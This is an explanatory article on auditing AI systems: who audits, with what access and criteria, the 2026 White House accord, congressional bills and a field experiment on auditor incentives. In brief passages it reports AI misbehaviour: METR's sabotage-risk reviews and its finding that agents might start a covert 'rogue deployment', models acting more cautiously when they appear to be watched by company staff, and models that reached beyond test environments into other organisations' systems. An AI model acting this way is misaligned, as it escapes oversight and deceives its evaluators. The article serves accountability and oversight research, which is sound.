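# Auditing AI systems: who should do it, when, by which measures and against what reference standards

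## What is an AI audit?

In an AI audit, an auditor systematically compares an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, medical tools and the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Most people who read audits cannot do the checks themselves. For example, a rejected job applicant cannot see how the software scored everyone else, and an insurer cannot inspect a company's unreleased model.

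*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of an AI audit as comparing how a system behaves with how it should behave. The auditor has to choose inputs that bring out the system's real behaviour and decide what the right output would have been. The paper's example is motion-capture software that estimates the length of a person's forearm. "Length" could mean the length of a bone, which nobody can observe directly in a living person, or the distance between two points on the skin, which changes as the arm moves. Auditors call the answers they treat as correct the ground truth, and there is no agreed ground truth for forearm length.

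### The four parts of an audit

Much of the vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit criteria. That gives four parts:

- the thing audited, which may be a system, a company or one of the company's procedures (the company or agency responsible is the auditee);
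- the criteria, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policy;
- the evidence, meaning test results, records and statements that the auditor can verify;
- the conclusion, which the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Suppose such a tool selects 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For women, it is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.8, the auditor concludes that the tool falls short. If the criterion were 0.7, the same evidence would support a pass.

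*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) draws on the team's experience of performing audits under the New York law and describes two approaches. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the tool. In an indirect verification, the auditee tests the tool and submits the results, and the auditor judges the quality of that work. The paper's procedure uses indirect verification, partly because an auditor who runs the tests may lack the independence to judge them, though Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. A reader who learns only that a tool "passed its audit" cannot tell whether the auditor tested the tool or reviewed the auditee's tests.

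Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, says that its new model is safe to release. "Safe" is too vague to audit because nobody has said what evidence would count against it, so the company and the auditor first need a narrower claim. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that two of its models already in use posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, audited Anthropic's case for this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), using evidence that included both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

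METR did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis separately. On the adequacy of the information, it found the evidence generally clear and thought more analysis would help in places. The review is closer to a referee's report on a scientific paper than to a pass mark, but it has all four parts.

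### What an audit is not

A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of test questions. An auditor may well use the score as evidence, but a hospital cannot tell from a score of 92% alone whether a diagnostic tool is good enough for its patients. The hospital also needs a requirement to compare the score with.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Developers promised both internal and external red teaming in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may mean either that the system is robust or that the team was unskilled. Auditors can use red teaming as one source of evidence, provided they report how hard the testers tried.

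Impact assessments differ from audits mainly in what they produce. For Lam and colleagues, an audit must reach a determination that its readers can act on, such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, add that the organisation under assessment usually runs the impact assessment itself, and that the assessment covers trade-offs and wider effects that an audit of a product's behaviour may leave out. The audit's narrower scope is not always better, because an audit can confirm that a policing tool meets its accuracy standard without anyone having asked whether the police should use it. The distinction is also less clear in practice. One of the third-party audits that Raji and colleagues cite is a human rights impact assessment that Facebook commissioned on its entry into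 Myanmar.

A certificate is a document that a recognised body issues after a successful audit or similar check. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment and attach a CE label before sale. In certain cases, a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, carries out the assessment (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Certificates are convenient because people can rely on them without reading the audit, but this is also why they mislead. Raji and colleagues give an example that was not a formal certificate but was used in much the same way. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Accuracy was the only criterion, and the company was facing legal action over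 how it had collected its images of faces.

The names for people who do this work are also unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the tidiest scheme. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation operating it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment is evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives assurance about stated information or compliance with a standard. Under these definitions, every auditor is an assessor, while someone who only runs capability tests is an evaluator.

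Few people keep to this definition, so looking for the four parts is more reliable than going by the label. METR calls its work on Anthropic's 2025 report an "external review", but Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale of how much confidence an audit supports. Britain's Online Safety Act has a "skilled person's report", which *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) discusses alongside the external audits in EU platform law. Raji and colleagues observe that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally called audits, and Lam and colleagues also avoid the word when the investigators lack adequate access. Verma and colleagues do call such work an audit.

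### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in their relationship to the organization they audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, often through an internal ethics or safety team. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines the product, as when a public agency tests a facial recognition product for bias as part of buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider, such as a certification body or a regulator, examines the product. Raji and colleagues mention, for example, that the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

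Sources differ on how to classify a consultancy that a developer hires and pays. ISO treats an audit on the organisation's own behalf as first-party, even if someone else performs it, and reserves "third-party" for independent auditing organisations and public authorities. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors as second-party and limits the third-party label to organisations with no contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues take a position between these two, allowing the auditee to pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Readers who see the phrase "independent third-party audit" therefore still need to find out who hired the auditor and on what terms.

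### Degrees of access

An auditor's ability to find problems depends on how much access the auditee grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories of access from software testing.

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. For a hiring tool, the auditor would submit applications and record the scores. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to the words it might produce next. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the full system, including the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, which can bring out a harmful ability that doesn't appear in ordinary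 use and that questioning alone might never reveal.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is independent of these degrees and covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Without it, an auditor with access to all of a model's weights might still not know where the company got its data.

Papers on AI auditing disagree less about the minimum access an audit needs than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues agree that querying a system is useful, but object to audits that stop there.

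### A short history

AI auditing was adapted from a social science method. Harvey and colleagues trace it to field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers might send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. The method suits software well because an auditor can repeat a query as often as needed.

Outsiders conducted the early audits that drew public attention, and they examined systems already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a score used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. That finding started a long dispute about which error rates should match across groups. Another outside study, Gender Shades, examined facial recognition. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST had regularly tested such products for years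 without measuring demographic differences, and so had missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified.

From about 2020, researchers also developed frameworks for audits inside companies before release, when staff can still inspect the source code and training data and change the product. A US Federal Reserve supervisory letter had already called for similar evaluations of banks' models. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Lawmakers meanwhile began to require outside audits, first for narrow uses such as hiring in New York and then for large online platforms in Europe.

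Audits of frontier developers came later. Surveying the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in their strict sense, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and assessments were done once, even though companies kept changing the systems. METR's October 2025 review was an early exception. In February and March 2026, METR ran a larger pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

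In December 2026 six companies, the same four plus Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The choices behind every audit

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that they differ on five points: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what has to happen after the report. For an AI audit, someone must also decide when to test, which metric (a rule that turns test results into a number) to use, how many cases to run, which dataset to use, and how to present the result to the public.

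These questions cannot be settled one at a time. A journalist with no ties to the developer is independent but usually has black-box access at best, and so can say little about how the company trained its model or how it uses unreleased versions. An in-house team can see all of that but will convince few outsiders. An outside firm under contract may get good access, but Lam and colleagues note that client confidentiality often keeps the industry's findings from the public.

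Timing also limits the evidence. Before a hiring tool goes into use, there are no records of its real decisions, so the auditor has to use old or invented applications, which may not resemble the ones the tool will process. Waiting for real records removes that problem, but the tool may harm applicants in the meantime. The date of an audit also limits which systems its findings cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns another of Anthropic's risk reports, applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR states that it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

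The choice of metric depends on the data available. To calculate a hiring tool's error rate, an auditor must know which decisions were wrong, but an employer seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The auditor can still compare selection rates across groups, which show whether the tool favours one group but not whether it picks good workers. The comparison requires knowing each applicant's group and having enough applicants in the smaller groups to give a stable figure.

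Under the White House timetable, auditors could also start work on technical safety controls before there is a minimum standard to audit them against. The six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for those controls.

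## Who should carry out the audit?

No type of auditor has everything an AI audit needs. The table compares seven candidates. "Power to compel" means legal authority to demand evidence or changes, and "capacity" means enough people and computing power to finish the work.

| Auditor | Competence | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Detailed knowledge of the product | Full | Weak, since the auditee employs it | None over senior management | Available at once |
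| Accounting or certification firm | Strong on records and controls, mixed on testing models | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who hires it and on its other business | None beyond the contract | Large, with room to grow |
| Specialist nonprofit | Strong on testing frontier models | Whatever the developer allows | Some refuse developers' money, but personal ties are close | None | Small |
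| Government institute | Strong where it can recruit specialists | Mostly voluntary, though staff can hold security clearances | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Little without a new law | Depends on its budget |
| Regulator | Often has to build it | Set by law | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Strong | Slow to expand |
| Academics and journalists | Uneven | Usually black-box | Strong | None, apart from publicity | A few targets at a time |
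| Groups representing affected people | Strong on real harms, often weak on engineering | Usually black-box, plus members' experience | Strong towards companies, but they speak for one side | Lawsuits and publicity | Small |

Internal teams can stop a bad product before it reaches anyone. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) mention the case in *Who Audits the Auditors?* as an exception to the usual secrecy about internal audits. But Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told them that lawyers at some companies blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

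Outsiders who audit a system without permission may face legal risks. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that collecting data automatically often breaches a website's terms of service, which US computer crime law may treat as an offence. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't break that law, but other courts disagreed and the journalist still felt at risk. Groups that represent affected people can sometimes use the law to challenge a system. In 2020 Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that had sued over a Home Office visa algorithm, announced that the department would abandon it.

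Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If the developer employs specialists in a field and the audit team has none, nobody can audit that part of the work. By this test, few organisations could audit a frontier developer alone, and Brundage and colleagues accordingly suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

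The tester's identity may even affect the result. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer apparent AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but they are another reason to doubt self-testing. A company's own staff, or an outside auditor whom the model mistakes for staff, may see more careful behaviour than the public does.

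### The 2022 survey of auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied how AI auditors work. They compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work, interviewed leading practitioners and sent a survey to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and respondents could choose more than one role. The survey's second-party category includes contractors hired by the developer.

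No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. But third-party auditors were more open about their results. Half of them always disclosed their results, while 30% of the first- and second-party auditors disclosed theirs about half the time or less.

The survey also found a gap between what auditors think important and what they do:

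- **Disclosure.** Some 82% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of at least the key results. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied audit results.
- **Affected people.** Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Two supplied documents showing that they had done so.
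- **Real-world harm.** About three-quarters of auditors checked a system's accuracy and the quality of its training data. Only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision.

Confidentiality agreements explain part of the gap, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues say they cannot tell why so few auditors documented their work with affected people. Some may have done the work and been unable to share it. The figures for each type of auditor come from 16 people or fewer, and 90 of the 152 responses came from the United States. The survey predates audits of frontier developers, so its findings apply more to hiring tools and credit scores than to chatbots.

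The survey's most useful finding is that many auditors lack the power to make auditees fix problems. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they could not require changes before a system went into use. Four in five had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Changing the type of auditor would not solve this, because neither a certification firm nor a nonprofit can force changes if the client is free to ignore its report. Respondents seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since about 95% wanted the law to require audits, although they split over whether to cover all AI systems (42%) or only high-stakes ones (53%).

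### When public bodies should audit

Governments that require audits by law must decide whether to do the work themselves. To help answer this question, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, almost all American, from other high-risk industries. They cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

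Public bodies did more of the auditing where four things were high: the possible harm to third parties, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Public bodies also did more in markets with few companies, where a small agency can keep up with the audits.

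From these cases the paper derives a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If people understand the risks well and the test is standardised, the auditee can select its own auditor. Otherwise the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
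3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

Stein and colleagues would have a public body take part directly in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, perhaps in a team with appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Such a test may require access to the model's internals, it takes rare expertise, and a detailed report could itself be dangerous. Auditing whether the developer follows its own risk-management procedures is closer to work that private firms already do in other industries. Stein and colleagues would leave these audits to a private market under public oversight, along with most security audits and standard benchmark tests.

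Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, and that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff. They based the second estimate on the staffing of existing regulators, scaled to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from the medical device regulator gives 100 to 200 people, from the aviation regulator 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They call these figures first approximations, and the choice of regulator changes the result by a factor of ten or more.

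The argument has two larger problems. Stein and colleagues show who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor fits the type of risk, so a country that copied the pattern might copy its failures too. Their procedure also depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on criticality and several other factors, then averaged the scores. Company accounts averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could fall anywhere between 1.7, just above financial securities, and 2.86, above nuclear power.

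A low criticality score is harder to defend now than in 2024. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic's four cases involved unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Possible harm to third parties is one of the four parts of criticality, so these incidents count towards it even if they have done little damage so far.

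The right division of labour between public bodies and private auditors may also change over time. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medicine and several kinds of cybersecurity learned enough from continued access to companies' information to write more standardised guidance, and private auditors then gradually took over some of the work. On this view, governments should audit AI directly while the methods are new, partly to learn how to supervise others later.

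### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both for-profit and nonprofit, to do the auditing. They agree that developers should not audit themselves, but they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed to keep standards high. To prevent weak private audits, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Several co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional stake in the proposal.

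Both papers give private auditors a large role and the government some part in supervising them. They differ mainly on the deepest tests for the most dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors secure access to a model's internals, while Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly because the material is sensitive and the testing needs to be independent.

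A government could appoint a nonprofit or a specialist firm as auditor, clear its staff to handle secrets, and receive the full results. Stein and colleagues' procedure allows for this arrangement, which would draw on private expertise without letting the developer choose its auditor. However, they warn that publicly appointed auditors in other industries often have conflicts of interest too, for example because they also do consulting work, so public appointment alone does not make an auditor independent.

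Developers see outside auditors as helpers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, set out its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Its position is that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It describes three jobs for outsiders:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test that the model only narrowly passed, or examine whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge.
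- Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method, or attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.
- Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff that it lacks, such as biosecurity experts.

Only the first two are audits in any useful sense. Someone who supplements the internal team helps produce the evidence, so they should not later judge it. The Frontier Model Forum also says that sufficiently independent staff inside the company can sometimes do the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues would not accept that as a third-party audit.

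The deeper disagreement is about who sets the terms of an audit. In the Forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they judge most useful, and assessors get the minimum information necessary. This protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but it also lets a company with something to hide decide how closely it is examined. The Forum makes a good point, though, that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and a law requiring audits would not by itself create more.

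### The White House accord

The US government's current approach leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI) with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Mascellino lists Musk under his AI company xAI, while the later White House statement lists him under SpaceX.

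The two-page accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
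3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

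The accord set no dates. The deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. According to the White House statement that Stan summarises, the companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Their minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

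The wording allows very different audits. In September, the outsider's job was to assess whether a company's controls work. In December, it was to "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A certification firm could do the first job largely by examining records and procedures, but the second suggests repeatedly testing the models, which requires different staff. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also widens the choice, because an evaluator need not reach any conclusion about the company. Because the companies are writing the internal standards, an auditor who applies them will judge each company against rules it chose.

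### Who counts as qualified?

In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026), Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, writes that the accord has a more basic gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for a general endorsement.

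Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She argues that the profession has spent decades developing such standards for accounts, cybersecurity and privacy, but concedes that experience with internal controls doesn't qualify a firm to test a model's behaviour, and that technical skill doesn't qualify an evaluator to judge governance.

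Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited assessors would bring it business. A-LIGN, another certification firm, has the same interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. The gap that Desai describes is real despite these commercial interests. It is less clear that accreditation should fill it, since a scheme built on experience with conventional audits could shut out the nonprofits that know most about testing frontier models. Costanza-Chock and colleagues worried that journalists, researchers and community groups could be similarly excluded, and their respondents put accreditation among their lowest priorities.

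Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing nonprofit evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Much of the criticism concerns people at METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

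Critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. A prior belief that AI is dangerous might make an evaluator too harsh, whereas friends and spouses at AI companies might make one too lenient. Neither concern shows that METR got anything wrong, and Curi reports no specific error in its findings. The personal ties still matter, because readers who cannot check the work have to rely on the people who did it. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to testing models. Excluding all of them would remove many of the people who know how to do this testing.

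The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complains that many existing evaluations measure only performance. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the skills and the incentive to find faults, but they would also gain from exaggerating them, and few companies would show a competitor their unreleased models. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, but one person could not supply the range of skills that Chiodo describes or audit six companies.

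### Who would audit under the bills in Congress?

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits, with the government setting the safety standards. By early December there were three main bills on frontier AI in Congress, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but they would put different people in charge of testing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

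| Bill | Who would test the models | What the tests would support |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government-set safety standards, with power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence that a developer needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Oversight without binding federal safety standards |

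The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend for critical tests. Its evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally and again before release. Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". However, the evaluators would work inside the companies. In Krywko, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because outsiders who share an office with staff may come to share their outlook. This could also happen to government employees, though the developer would not be their employer.

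The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills are closer to the model of Brundage and colleagues, in which outside organisations do the testing and the government supervises. Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 already proposed audits of frontier developers. Under either bill, much would depend on which organisations the regulator accepted, so the argument about METR and the certification firms would become one for the Commerce Department rather than the companies.

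The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, about a year and a half after the six companies are due to have hired auditors of their own choosing.

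## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. A common safeguard is to fix the fee in advance, so the auditor earns the same whatever it concludes. But a critical report can still make the company less likely to hire the auditor again. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and is 90% likely to rehire it after a favourable report but only 50% likely after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income the following year.

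Reports can become too favourable without anyone telling an outright lie:

1. The company compares several auditors and picks one with a reputation for being cheap or easy to work with.
2. Other auditors notice what wins contracts and lower their prices.
3. To make a profit at the lower price, they run fewer tests and so find fewer problems.
4. In doubtful cases, an auditor who has worked with the company's staff for months gives them the benefit of the doubt.
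5. Strict auditors lose clients, so the market becomes more lenient even if no individual auditor changes.

Auditors of frontier developers also need access to future models, and the developer can deny it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may pressure auditors to soften their findings. Auditors can face this pressure even if they take no money from the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

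The strongest evidence on how to fix this comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996, and the plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do it.

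The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these seemingly strict rules, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

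The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
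- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 59% of readings over the limit and 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

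The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the new system. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

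About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11.

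The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which meant that accurate audits gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection of their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants just over the limit.

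The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They could not test its parts separately because every plant in the new system received all of them. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also expect the parts to depend on each other. Central payment without random assignment would still let plants choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could accept higher pay and still do poor work if nobody checked it.

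### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors behaved differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked their work. AI auditors probably do too, so it makes sense to fix how they are hired and checked before questioning their character.

Repeat measurements would be easy to apply to narrow systems. For a hiring tool, a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records. A regulator could also look for results that cluster just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and many reported ratios fall between 0.80 and 0.82, either employers are adjusting their tools until they just pass or auditors are adjusting the figures. Repeating some of the measurements would show which.

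Frontier models are harder to check this way. The Gujarat engineers could take the same kind of sample from the same pipe, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will sabotage its developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor redo some audits with the same access, and tracking how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose careless work, but it would not show who was right when two careful auditors disagreed. An accuracy bonus would also be risky, since it might reward auditors for guessing what their colleagues will say.

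Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than there are organisations that can test frontier models in depth. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this.

The biggest difference is in enforcement, because the Gujarat regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off. If no one with comparable authority receives an AI auditor's reports, making the auditor more honest may improve the reports without changing what the developer does.

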